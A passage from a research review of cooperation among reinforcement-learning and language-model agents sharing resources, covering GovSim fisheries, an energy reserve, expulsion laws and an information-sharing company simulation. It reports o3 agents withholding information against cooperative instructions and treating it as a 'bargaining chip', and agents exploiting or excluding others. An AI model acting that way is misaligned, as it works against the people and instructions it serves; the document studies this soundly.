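where the sums run over the other agents. α is the agent's aversion to being behind, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and β is its aversion to being ahead, which they compare to guilt. Agents rarely pick apples on the same step, so the formula compares running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

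e now = γλ × e one step ago + reward now

Here γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how fast old rewards fade.

Suppose an agent has a running total of 4, one rival has 10 and three other agents have 0. With α = 5, the gap reduces the agent's reward by 5/4 × 6 = 7.5 on every step while it lasts. In this version of the harvest game, agents can use the beam to fine each other, which takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. Fining the rival therefore loses the agent 1 point but removes the 7.5-point penalty, so the agent learns to fine others that get ahead by over-harvesting.

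Envy worked well in the harvest game, even when only one of the five agents had it, while guilt helped only slightly. In the clean-up game, envy did not help, but groups of five guilty agents collected far more than ordinary learners, and two of the five regularly cleaned. Cleaning reduces guilt directly because it grows apples for others. A fine does not make cleaning more attractive, but it punishes over-harvesting at the right moment. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, the benefit disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from warning agents early of a distant loss.

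The improvement in the harvest game came with large losses, because each fine destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples. Every agent also has to observe every other agent's running total at each step. In a fishery, this would require prompt and honest reports of every boat's catch.

A selfish newcomer to the clean-up game can stay in the orchard and pick the apples that grow because the guilty agents clean. Hughes and colleagues call the guilty agents "quite exploitable" because guilt works only if a large part of the group has it. An envious agent in the harvest game is harder to exploit because it fines the newcomer, but the policing itself reduces the group's reward.

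*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) handles the timing problem differently, by applying preferences for altruism and fairness to agents' returns, which add up rewards over time. It tests this method in both games.

### Learning to pay others

An agent that would rather pick apples can also pay somebody else to clean. Simply adding a "pay" action to ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly, because the recipient may need many games to change its behaviour, while the payer only learns from what happens within each game. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, therefore gave each agent a separate payment function, which takes what the agent sees and what the others do and sets a payment for each of them. Learning then proceeds in four steps:

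1. The agents play a game and receive their ordinary rewards plus any payments.
2. Each agent adjusts its policy to earn more of both.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each payer adjusts its payment function to increase

own ordinary reward in the second game − c × payments made in the first game

where c is the weight on the cost of paying. To make this adjustment, the payer calculates how a slightly higher payment would have changed the recipient's learning, and how that change would have affected its own reward.

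The two boats in the previous section show how this leads to cooperation. A boat loses 1 by holding back, so it learns to hold back if the other boat pays it at least 1 more for that than for defecting. The payer gains 2 when the other boat holds back, so it learns to raise the payment for holding back and lower the payment for defecting. Yang and colleagues prove that two agents that learn this way end up cooperating in this game, and their experiments confirm it.

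They also tested two agents in small clean-up games. One agent learned to clean, while the other picked almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Together they collected more than guilty agents or ordinary learners, and nearly as much as agents trained centrally to maximise the group's total. Ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

In these tests, the payer lost little or nothing by making a payment. In the prisoner's dilemma, c was 0. In the clean-up game it was 0.0001, so a payment of 2, worth twice as much as an apple to the recipient, counted as a loss of only 0.0002 to the payer. In the boats' game, a payment between 1 and 2 would leave both better off even if the payer lost the full amount. But the clean-up results do not show how well the method would work if every point the cleaner received came out of the harvester's score.

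An agent that rewards others needs to know their observations, actions and rewards, and that they learn by reinforcement. In the basic version, it also has access to the parameters of their policies. Yang and colleagues built another version that estimates these parameters from behaviour. It learned more slowly but still solved a simpler game in which one agent has to hold a door open for another.

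A payer can exploit other agents or be exploited by them. When Yang and colleagues paired a payer with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the payer defected while paying the other agent to cooperate. In the clean-up game, they periodically tested the harvester's payments on scripted agents. Late in training, the harvester also paid an agent that fired its cleaning beam and missed, probably because the harvester's usual partner no longer missed. A selfish newcomer could take advantage of this by pretending to clean. Yang and colleagues did not test such a newcomer, but they say that how to stop agents from using payments to exploit others is still an open question.

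More recently, *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* reports that its incentive method, DRIVE, works with twelve agents in the harvest game even when reward sizes change during training.

### Anticipating how others will learn

An agent can also influence what others learn through its ordinary actions, without making payments. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method for this called LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies, such as their probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome, and let V₁ and V₂ be the total rewards the agents can expect. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the other agent would stay the same. A LOLA agent changes θ₁ to increase

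V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Δθ₂ is the change the other agent is about to make if it is an ordinary learner, and η is the size of its learning step. For small steps, this adds a term proportional to

∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

to the agent's usual adjustment. The first factor is how much a change in the other agent's policy would help the LOLA agent. The second is how the LOLA agent's own policy affects what the other agent learns. If one boat cooperates only after the other has cooperated, the other boat learns that cooperation pays. The extra term therefore pushes a boat towards tit for tat.

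Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the boats' game with 3 subtracted from every payoff. The table adds the 3 back, so 2 means full cooperation and 1 means that both boats always defect.

| Pair of learners | First agent's reward per round | Second agent's reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and ordinary | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| LOLA and ordinary | 1.72 | 1.46 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 1.96 | 1.96 |
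| LOLA and second-order LOLA | 1.86 | 1.83 |

A selfish newcomer that learns in the ordinary way lowers its LOLA partner's reward from 1.96 to 1.72, but it would do better by using LOLA too. Second-order LOLA, which assumes that the other agent is already using LOLA, gains no advantage. Foerster and colleagues did not test a newcomer that searches more widely for ways to exploit LOLA, but they expect such ways to exist unless LOLA is itself an equilibrium. LOLA also cannot influence an agent that never learns, because it works by changing what other agents learn.

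The results in the table require exact knowledge of the other agent's policy and rewards. Foerster and colleagues also tested less informed agents in a game where two players collect red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, this fell to about 60%. None of these games has a resource that regrows.

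LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead. According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a later method called M-FOS addresses this by treating the whole learning process as a game. An outer agent observes how all the players' policies change and chooses the policy of an inner agent that plays against them. Another successor, Advantage Alignment, avoids predicting the other agents' learning steps. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula, in which agent i values an action at

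Aᵢ + βγ × Σⱼ (discounted sum of i's past advantages) × Aⱼ

An action's advantage, A, is how much better it is for an agent than what that agent would usually do, and β sets the strength of the effect. The sum in brackets acts like a caring weight that depends on how the agent's recent actions have turned out for it. If they have turned out well, the agent favours actions that help the others, and if they have turned out badly, actions that harm them. The method can handle more than two agents.

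Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents can learn to cooperate without any special rule for anticipating others. Their agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Half of their opponents were other learners, and half followed fixed strategies drawn at random. Each agent had to work out from the moves alone what kind of opponent it was facing. The agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they learned to defect when the researchers told them who their opponents were or trained them only against other learners.

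Weis and colleagues explain this with a mechanism proposed by Meulemans and colleagues, which they tested in stages. An agent that has met many strategies learns to adapt to its opponent during a game. This makes it vulnerable to extortion, in which an opponent rewards it just enough to keep it cooperating on unfair terms. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each made the other more cooperative.

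The same experiments show how a newcomer could exploit an adaptable agent. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had trained only against fixed strategies, and a new agent trained against it learned to take the larger share of the reward. To resist exploitation, an agent therefore seems to need either to keep learning or to have already met extorters. Weis and colleagues tested only the prisoner's dilemma, so it is unclear whether the mechanism would also work in the harvest game, where an agent must first recognise from scattered apples that another has over-harvested.

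### Mixed and uniform populations

In most of these experiments, all the agents had the same preferences. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a mixture works better. They gave each agent a target angle, based on social value orientation, for the balance between others' rewards and its own. The agent receives

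own reward − w × |target angle − actual angle|

where the tangent of the actual angle is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. At 45° the agent wants equal rewards, and at 90° it wants others to have everything. At 0° it is not purely self-interested, because it loses a little whenever the others earn anything.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. In mixed populations, the targets had a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. The table shows the group's total reward, with equality in brackets.

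| Population | Harvest | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |
| All 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |

Uniform altruists collected the most apples in the harvest game, but a few agents received most of the reward. Some agents had to pick the apples even though all of them wanted the others to have them, so a few specialised in collecting while most settled into helping. Rewards were much more equal in both games in the mixed population with an average of 75°, which also had by far the highest total in clean-up.

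Across all populations, the median agent also earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones (27.8 versus 15.8 in the harvest game, and 14.4 versus 4.2 in clean-up). This does not prove that the mixture was responsible, because there was no uniform population at 75°. Strong but incomplete altruism might have worked just as well if every agent had had the same amount. Mixed and uniform populations can be compared directly only at 45°, where the differences in total reward were small relative to the variation between runs. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread seemed to help slightly in the harvest game when the average angle was high, but had no clear effect in clean-up.

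Agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch, stayed further from other harvesters and cleaned more. They also tended to go to the river before the orchard ran out of apples.

### The games in 2026

Both games remain in use. Clean-up is now part of the Melting Pot 2.0 test suite, and *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses it to study how a fairness objective works at different levels of altruism.

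In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, language models write the agents' policies as computer programs and revise them to improve the group's results. According to the paper, the cooperation comes from optimising all the agents together and is not an equilibrium among self-interested agents. An owner who could replace one agent's program might therefore gain by free-riding.

*OpenSocialJax* (2026) includes a more open-ended version of clean-up for five agents, in which each sees only its own rewards. It measures how widely they share the work by the effective number of cleaners,

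1 / Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is agent i's share of the cleaning. The result is 5 if all five clean equally and 1 if one agent does everything. If one agent does half of the work and two others do a quarter each, it is about 2.7. One agent reasoned that it could rely on the others to clean while it concentrated on harvesting. The frontier models tested showed some promise, but none fully resolved this dilemma or the suite's other one.

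## Language-model agents drawing on a common resource

A language model can read the rules, work out a safe harvest and discuss it with the other agents before it takes anything, whereas a reinforcement learner has to strip an orchard many times to learn how much it can safely pick. This ought to make sharing easier for language models, and since 2024 researchers have tested whether it does by letting them manage simulated lakes, pastures and energy stores.

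### Five fishers and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent decides privately how much to catch. The agents then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the 100-ton limit, but the stock dies out if it falls below 5 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, so the agents could keep catching that amount indefinitely. Two other scenarios, in which shepherds share a pasture and factory owners pollute a river, use the same arithmetic.

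A run lasts up to 12 months. Agents that split the whole lake in the first month get 20 tons each, while agents that take 10 tons every month end up with 120. The table covers 15 runs per model, five in each scenario.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average harvest per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 | 59 |
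| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight other models | 0 of 15 | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

In Piatti and colleagues' group simulation, even the best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going in only 53% of runs. Part of the problem seems to have been arithmetic. When the models were given single harvesting decisions outside the simulation, they chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Scores on this test explained 92% of the variation in how long each model's groups survived.

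Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated limit. The sentence was based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?", which philosophers call universalization. Groups survived four months longer on average, and each agent's harvest rose by 29 units. The stated limit was the sustainable harvest, which agents often miscalculated on their own. The prompt therefore gave them both a moral reason to hold back and the correct number, and the experiment cannot show which helped.

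The monthly discussions also helped agents limit their use of the resource. In tests without them, agents running on the four models with the best survival rates overused the resource by 22%. Just over half of what agents said in the discussions was negotiation, and they usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable harvest.

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery scenario with three runs per set-up. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months in every run, while the smaller models emptied the lake within two months. With the universalization prompt, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models also lasted 12 months, but two older Llama 2 models still failed in the first month. The prompt also helped GPT-4o, which had been too cautious, by raising each agent's catch from 71 tons to 116.

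Curvo and colleagues also rewrote the lake as a shared house where rubbish piles up and somebody has to take it out, without changing the underlying mathematics. Of the 11 models they tested on both versions, three lasted 12 months in every run of the fishery and eight did so in the house. Some agents in the house proposed taking turns, but none did at the lake. The researchers suggest that the models learned this from text about household chores. A model's record in one simulated commons may therefore be weak evidence of how it would treat a server or a budget.

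### One agent that takes too much

A group that has learned to share a resource may not keep doing so when a new member joins. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents manage the resource for three months, then added a fifth that was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The proportion of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, and the average harvest per agent fell from 66 to 35. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large harvest at first, then cut back after the others talked to it.

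Curvo and colleagues mixed models in the fishery and found that the outcome depended on how many agents overfished in the first month, before they could talk to each other. With four copies of DeepSeek-V3 and one of GPT-4o-mini, the lake lasted 12 months in every run. With three copies of DeepSeek-V3 and two of GPT-4o-mini, it lasted that long in one run out of three, and with two and three, it never got past the first month. In one conversation, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had taken 20 tons agreed to take 10 after a DeepSeek-V3 agent proposed that limit. A single first-month catch of 20 tons would have left 40 tons in the lake, enough for it to recover, but several such catches left too little for a later agreement to save it.

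### A reserve that regrows

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a selfish agent that understood a shared store of energy would do, and compares this with the behaviour of language models. GovSim measures whether groups fail, but does not make this calculation for its lake.

Four copies of one model each run a household that produces and uses electricity. Each household has 7.25 kWh to spare during the day and needs 10 kWh at night. It can keep the surplus in its own battery or put some of it into a shared reserve. At night it can switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible use. Its own battery then covers what it can, and the household requests the rest from the reserve. If the requests add up to more than the reserve holds, every household gets the same fraction of its request and buys the remainder from the grid at a high price.

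Each agent has instructions to maintain its own "operational continuity" for as long as the run lasts, and learns from them that heavy use lowers the reserve's future capacity for everyone. Each round, the agent sees how full the reserve is and how much energy is expected to flow in. It cannot talk to the other agents or see what they took, and it does not know that the run will last 24 rounds. It has no instructions to preserve the reserve or help the others.

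The reserve is unlike a real battery in that it regrows by a rule that biologists use for fish:

regrowth per round = r × S × (1 − S/K)

where S is the amount in the reserve, K is its capacity and r sets the speed. An empty reserve has nothing to grow from, and a full one has no room to grow. Regrowth is greatest when the reserve is half full, where it equals r × K/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the most that users can take every round without running the stock down. With a capacity of 60 kWh and r = 0.611, the reserve gains 9.2 kWh per round when it holds 30, but only 6.9 when it holds 15 and 3.3 when it holds 6. Once the reserve is less than half full, overuse therefore gets worse by itself, because each fall in the reserve also reduces the next round's regrowth.

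A household that stores its whole surplus is still 2.75 kWh short each night, so the four together need 11 kWh from the reserve. Dividing this by the maximum sustainable yield gives the demand-to-yield ratio. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed only r, which gave ratios of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Regrowth can cover everything the households want at 0.8, but at 1.2 they have to do without about 1.8 kWh a night in total. This is roughly half a kWh per household, out of the 3 kWh that each can switch off.

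The researchers measured damage by the reserve gap. The gap for each round is how far the reserve is below half its capacity when the round ends, as a fraction of that half, and these values are averaged over the run. A round counts as 0 if the reserve is at least half full and as 1 if it is empty. The table gives each model's average gap over ten runs, followed by the calculated results for selfish households.

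| | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 1.2, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Selfish households, discount factor 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 | – |
| Selfish households, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

All three models preserved the reserve as long as regrowth could cover their needs, and ran it down when regrowth could not. At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs with the normal amount of reasoning. More than 93% of the grid power the households had to buy was bought in the second half of the run, so the agents harmed their own later supply.

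Grok's agents appear to have shown no restraint in their requests. If every household stores its surplus and asks for all the rest, requests in the first 12 rounds average 1.11 times the maximum sustainable yield, and the reserve runs out around round 14 or 15. In the experiment, Grok's requests averaged the same multiple of the yield, and its reserve ran out in round 14 on average.

The households then had to save energy anyway. Each was still 2.75 kWh short every night, but Grok's groups bought only about 28 kWh from the grid in the whole run. They must therefore have cut their use by around 2 kWh per household on each of the remaining nights, about four times the cut needed to keep the reserve going.

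### Selfish or impatient?

To see whether the households could have avoided this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what a planner would do if it counted all four households' outcomes. They assigned a loss of 1 to each kWh of grid power and ½ to each kWh switched off. At a discount factor of 0.95, the planner kept the reserve at least half full at every ratio.

In an approximate Nash equilibrium calculated for selfish households, the households also preserved the reserve at a discount factor of 0.95. At 0.90, they drained it about as much as Grok did. The discount factor matters because draining the reserve brings a benefit now and a loss later. A loss 14 rounds away counts for 49% of its full size at a discount factor of 0.95, but only 23% at 0.90.

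The language models therefore behaved more like impatient agents than merely selfish ones. In the fishery model of Levhari and Mirman, by contrast, selfishness alone ran the stock down even at a discount factor of 0.99. One difference is that a country in that model always gains from catching more fish, while a household gains nothing from electricity beyond what it needs that night.

However, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not claim to have measured how much the models value the future, and they point out that poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve regrows or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. The models also did not match impatient households in another test, where the reserve regrew faster but demand was higher, again with a ratio of 1.2. The models' gaps there were between 0.63 and 0.72, while selfish households with a discount factor of 0.90 had a gap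 of 0.19.

A patient agent might also drain the reserve because it expects the others to do so. If three households always ask for everything they need and the ratio is 1.2, the fourth would have to switch off about 1.8 kWh every night to sustain the reserve alone. If it lets the reserve run out, it has to switch off 2.75 kWh a night, but only from about round 15. At a discount factor of 0.95, the first option is equivalent to giving up 37 kWh now, and the second to giving up only 27. This rough calculation ignores wear on the reserve, but it suggests that draining may be a second equilibrium even for patient households. The researchers' search returned one approximate equilibrium for each setting, so it may have missed another.

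The agents also had to guess how long the run would last. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, a selfish agent can expect 10 rounds and should weigh the future as if its discount factor were 0.90. With a 5% chance, it can expect 20 rounds. An agent that guessed 10 rounds would have had a sound reason to take what it could, although its instructions did mention later rounds.

More reasoning cut Gemini's gap by more than three quarters but made no significant difference for GPT or Grok. The study tested three models, two of them small versions built for speed, and each played only against copies of itself. GovSim's results suggest that letting the agents talk might have helped.

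### People in the same game

People overfish too, so a failure by language models doesn't by itself show that they do worse than people. Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a version of the apple-harvest game from the previous section. Its six trees regrow their apples, but a tree disappears permanently if someone picks its last apple. The researchers added a bot that harvested without restraint and, up to three times per game, removed each apple with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%.

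Each group's score measured how well it maintained the number of apples and trees, equality, and regular access to food, compared with a baseline without disruptions. People scored higher than the GPT-4 agents, whether or not the players could talk. Talking helped the agents considerably but made little difference to people, who already did well without it. The GPT-4 agents tended to use up all the apples by the end of the game, at about 250 steps.

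The researchers then gave people a harder version with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth, and about 60% of the trees remained at the end. GPT-4 did not play this version because its groups had already exhausted the trees in the easier one. People and GPT-4 agents found apples at similar rates, so Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues think people may have preserved more trees by leaving the last apple on a tree.

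Some of the difference may arise because people watched the game on a screen, while GPT-4 received a written description of its surroundings. An agent that loses track of which apple is the last one can destroy a tree by accident. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence of how people compare with current models.

### From four agents to hundreds

Real systems may have far more than five users. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups by asking each model to write a strategy once and turn it into a short program. The programs then played without querying a model in every round. The researchers instructed the models to act selfishly for half of the strategies and to act for the group for the other half. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

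In one of three games, n agents share a stock S for 20 rounds. Each round, an agent can take either S/(2n) or twice that amount. If all agents take the smaller amount, half of the stock remains, and if the stock was full before they took from it, it grows back completely. If all take the larger amount, nothing is left for the rest of the game. The agents cannot talk, and they see only how many agents took the smaller amount in the previous round.

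With instructions to act for the group, Claude's and GPT's programs did well together in groups of up to 256. Gemini's programs did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 they achieved only half of the possible welfare, even though no selfish program was present.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users whose agents earned more. When agents played in groups of four, 56% of users ended up with an agent that acted for the group, and the population achieved 91% of the possible welfare. In groups of 64, only 19% did, and welfare fell to 15%.

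The researchers' explanation is that a small group sometimes consists entirely of agents that hold back, and these agents then do so well that other users copy them. A group of 64 almost always includes some selfish agents, which take twice as much as the rest while the stock lasts. The simulation left out talking, reputation and users who care about more than their agent's earnings. It also assumed that users could compare earnings, which is easier for trading programs than for assistants that book meeting rooms.

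### Norms, leaders and laws

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which language models can make and enforce their own rules, as many fishing communities do. Agents have to learn from experience how their actions lead to payoffs, whereas in GovSim they are told. Each round, agents in the new simulation decide how hard to fish, see how some of the others did, and may give up some of their own payoff to punish one of them. They then propose norms in plain language and vote on which one the group should adopt.

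Gupta and colleagues first checked the design with simple rule-following programs. Cooperation faded after round 15, when the researchers switched off punishment. They report that punishment and learning from successful peers can lead language models to cooperate, but that models differ systematically in how well they sustain cooperation.

In the GovSim fishery, the group can also elect a leader. Rehm (2026) reports in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* that Faulkner and colleagues tried this with leaders who steered the discussion but could not control anyone's catch. Rehm let agents write binding laws as short programs. Software tests each law and shows the agents what it would do. If a majority approves, the law applies from then on. Laws can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or expel a member.

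Each of the five agents needs 7 tons of fish per round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. Rehm ran eight models five times on each of three lakes. The table shows how often a group completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| Most fish the lake can hold | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tons throughout | 52.5% | 75% |
| Shrinks to 65 tons | 5% | 5% |
| Shrinks to 56 tons | 0% | 2.5% |

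The improvement on the first lake is encouraging, but it is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.21). When the third lake has shrunk, it yields only 28 tons per round, enough for four agents. Unless the group has savings, at least one agent has to leave or starve.

Agents often proposed expelling an agent but rarely agreed to it. Only 1.6% of these proposals passed when the preview named the agent to be expelled, compared with 35% of proposals for catch limits. To measure the preview's effect, Rehm reran the vote on versions of one law. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent to be expelled, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would take effect only in a later round, so that the preview named no one. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap.

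Two changes each raised the success rate on the third lake from 2.5% to 27.5%. When the models reasoned for longer, all the groups that succeeded did so by removing members. With 100 tons in a common treasury at the start, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five agents. The treasury could have covered the shortage of 7 tons per round for 14 rounds, longer than the whole run, but most groups failed to use it in time. Giving one agent the power to pass laws without a vote raised the success rate to only 15%, which was not a significant improvement.

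A group counts as successful in these rates even if it expelled someone, as long as nobody starved. A group can therefore protect a resource by shutting out a user, much as the reinforcement learners did with their beams. Anyone who judges the group only by the state of the resource would miss the exclusion.

### Stronger models

The 2024 finding that most models cannot manage even a simple lake is partly out of date. In the reproduction, DeepSeek-V3 caught 119 of the possible 120 tons per agent. But newer models do not always succeed. Without laws, Rehm's eight models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, failed to keep the fishery going for 12 rounds in 11 of 40 runs on the first lake, although that lake could yield 50 tons per round and the agents needed only 35.

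The 2026 studies mostly used small, cheap models, often with little reasoning, and none tested the strongest models available in autumn 2026. Better reasoning should help where agents fail because they misjudge how a resource regrows, as many seem to have done in GovSim. It may not help where each agent correctly expects the others to take as much as they can. In *CoopEval*, for example, reasoning did not stop models from defecting.

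Repeating the energy study with a stronger model could help separate these causes. If the model preserved the reserve when told how long the run would last, its earlier guess about the length was probably part of the problem. If it preserved the reserve only when the agents could talk, the problem was more likely that no agent could rely on the others to limit their use.

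## Language-model agents sharing information and code

An agent that sends another agent a sales figure still has the figure, whereas a fish that one agent catches is gone for the others. Code is somewhere in between, because any number of agents can read the same file, but each edit changes what the others work with. When agents do badly at sharing information or code, they may be unwilling to help one another or unable to coordinate, and these problems need different remedies.

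### Helping at no cost

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) simulates a company where ten copies of one model work for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and the agents start with different ones. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes, without penalty. It keeps a copy of whatever it sends, and a public directory shows who holds what.

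An agent earns $10,000 for each finished task it submits. It earns nothing for sending information, but all agents have instructions to cooperate and maximise the company's total revenue. Because the sender loses nothing by sharing, any positive caring weight makes sharing worthwhile, and the instructions correspond to a weight of 1.

The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A simple program that followed this policy finished 204, which Yadav and colleagues call perfect play. The table shows the number of tasks the models finished as a percentage of 204, averaged over five runs.

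| Model | Model makes all choices | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The more capable o3 finished far behind o3-mini. Across the eight models, a general measure of capability did not predict the results, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

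### Unwilling or unable?

The last two columns come from a test that distinguishes between the two explanations. In one version, software requests every missing piece on the agents' behalf, so they only have to reply and submit. In the other, software answers every request truthfully, so the agents only have to ask and submit.

o3 reached 95% when replies were automatic, which shows that it could ask for the right information and finish its tasks. It reached only 15% when requests were automatic, which suggests that it withheld information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, usually helped when another agent asked but did poorly when it had to ask.

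Withholding explains only part of o3's shortfall. With automatic requests, o3 also submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it had all four pieces. If it had submitted the rest, it would have finished about 73 tasks, or 36% of perfect play, plus some of the new tasks that would have replaced them. The result for o3-mini is even harder to interpret, because it fell from 50% to 17% when software took over the asking. Better requests should not reduce output by themselves, but the software sent requests to every listed holder in every round, so the agents may have struggled to keep up with their messages.

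Yadav and colleagues also searched the agents' private notes for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information would be "a great bargaining chip". But only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes contained such phrases, so deliberate withholding is a less convincing explanation for its low score.

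### Protocols, bonuses and hidden progress

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes. The first gave agents an explicit protocol for requesting what they needed, sending what others requested and submitting at once. The second paid the sender a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece it shared. The third hid the other agents' revenues, along with public notices and the agent's own earlier notes. The table gives the average number of tasks finished, out of 204, for six of the models.

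| Model | No change | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, as one would expect if it had been unwilling to share. But GPT-5-mini, which also seemed to withhold information, gained more from the protocol. It may not have inferred that maximising total revenue required answering every request. Hiding progress helped o3-mini the most, but it changed three things at once, so the experiment does not establish whether comparison with others had made the agents competitive. Claude Sonnet 4's drop from 132 to 112 is within the variation between runs.

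Larger groups completed a smaller share of the possible tasks. Going from ten agents to 20 raised the number of tasks that perfect play would complete to 400, but DeepSeek-R1 completed about as many as it had with ten.

All eight models date from 2025. *CoCoBench* (2026) covers newer models in simulated physical tasks, where average success fell from 49% with two agents to 43% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 held up comparatively well as teams grew. A low success rate could reflect either unwillingness to help or lack of skill, so these results do not show whether newer models still withhold information when helping has no downside for them.

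### Two features in one codebase

Programmers who work on the same software usually edit separate copies and then merge their changes. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents can do the same. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents must each add a different feature to the same code. In one example, making images editable and adding backups both require changes to the code that saves data.

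Experienced programmers wrote the features and their tests. For each group of features, they also wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests, so that the features would be compatible in principle. In 77% of the tasks, however, the reference solutions for the two features conflict. Each agent sees only its own feature and copy of the code, but can message its partner at any time. A program then merges their changes and runs both sets of tests, and the pair succeeds only if both features work.

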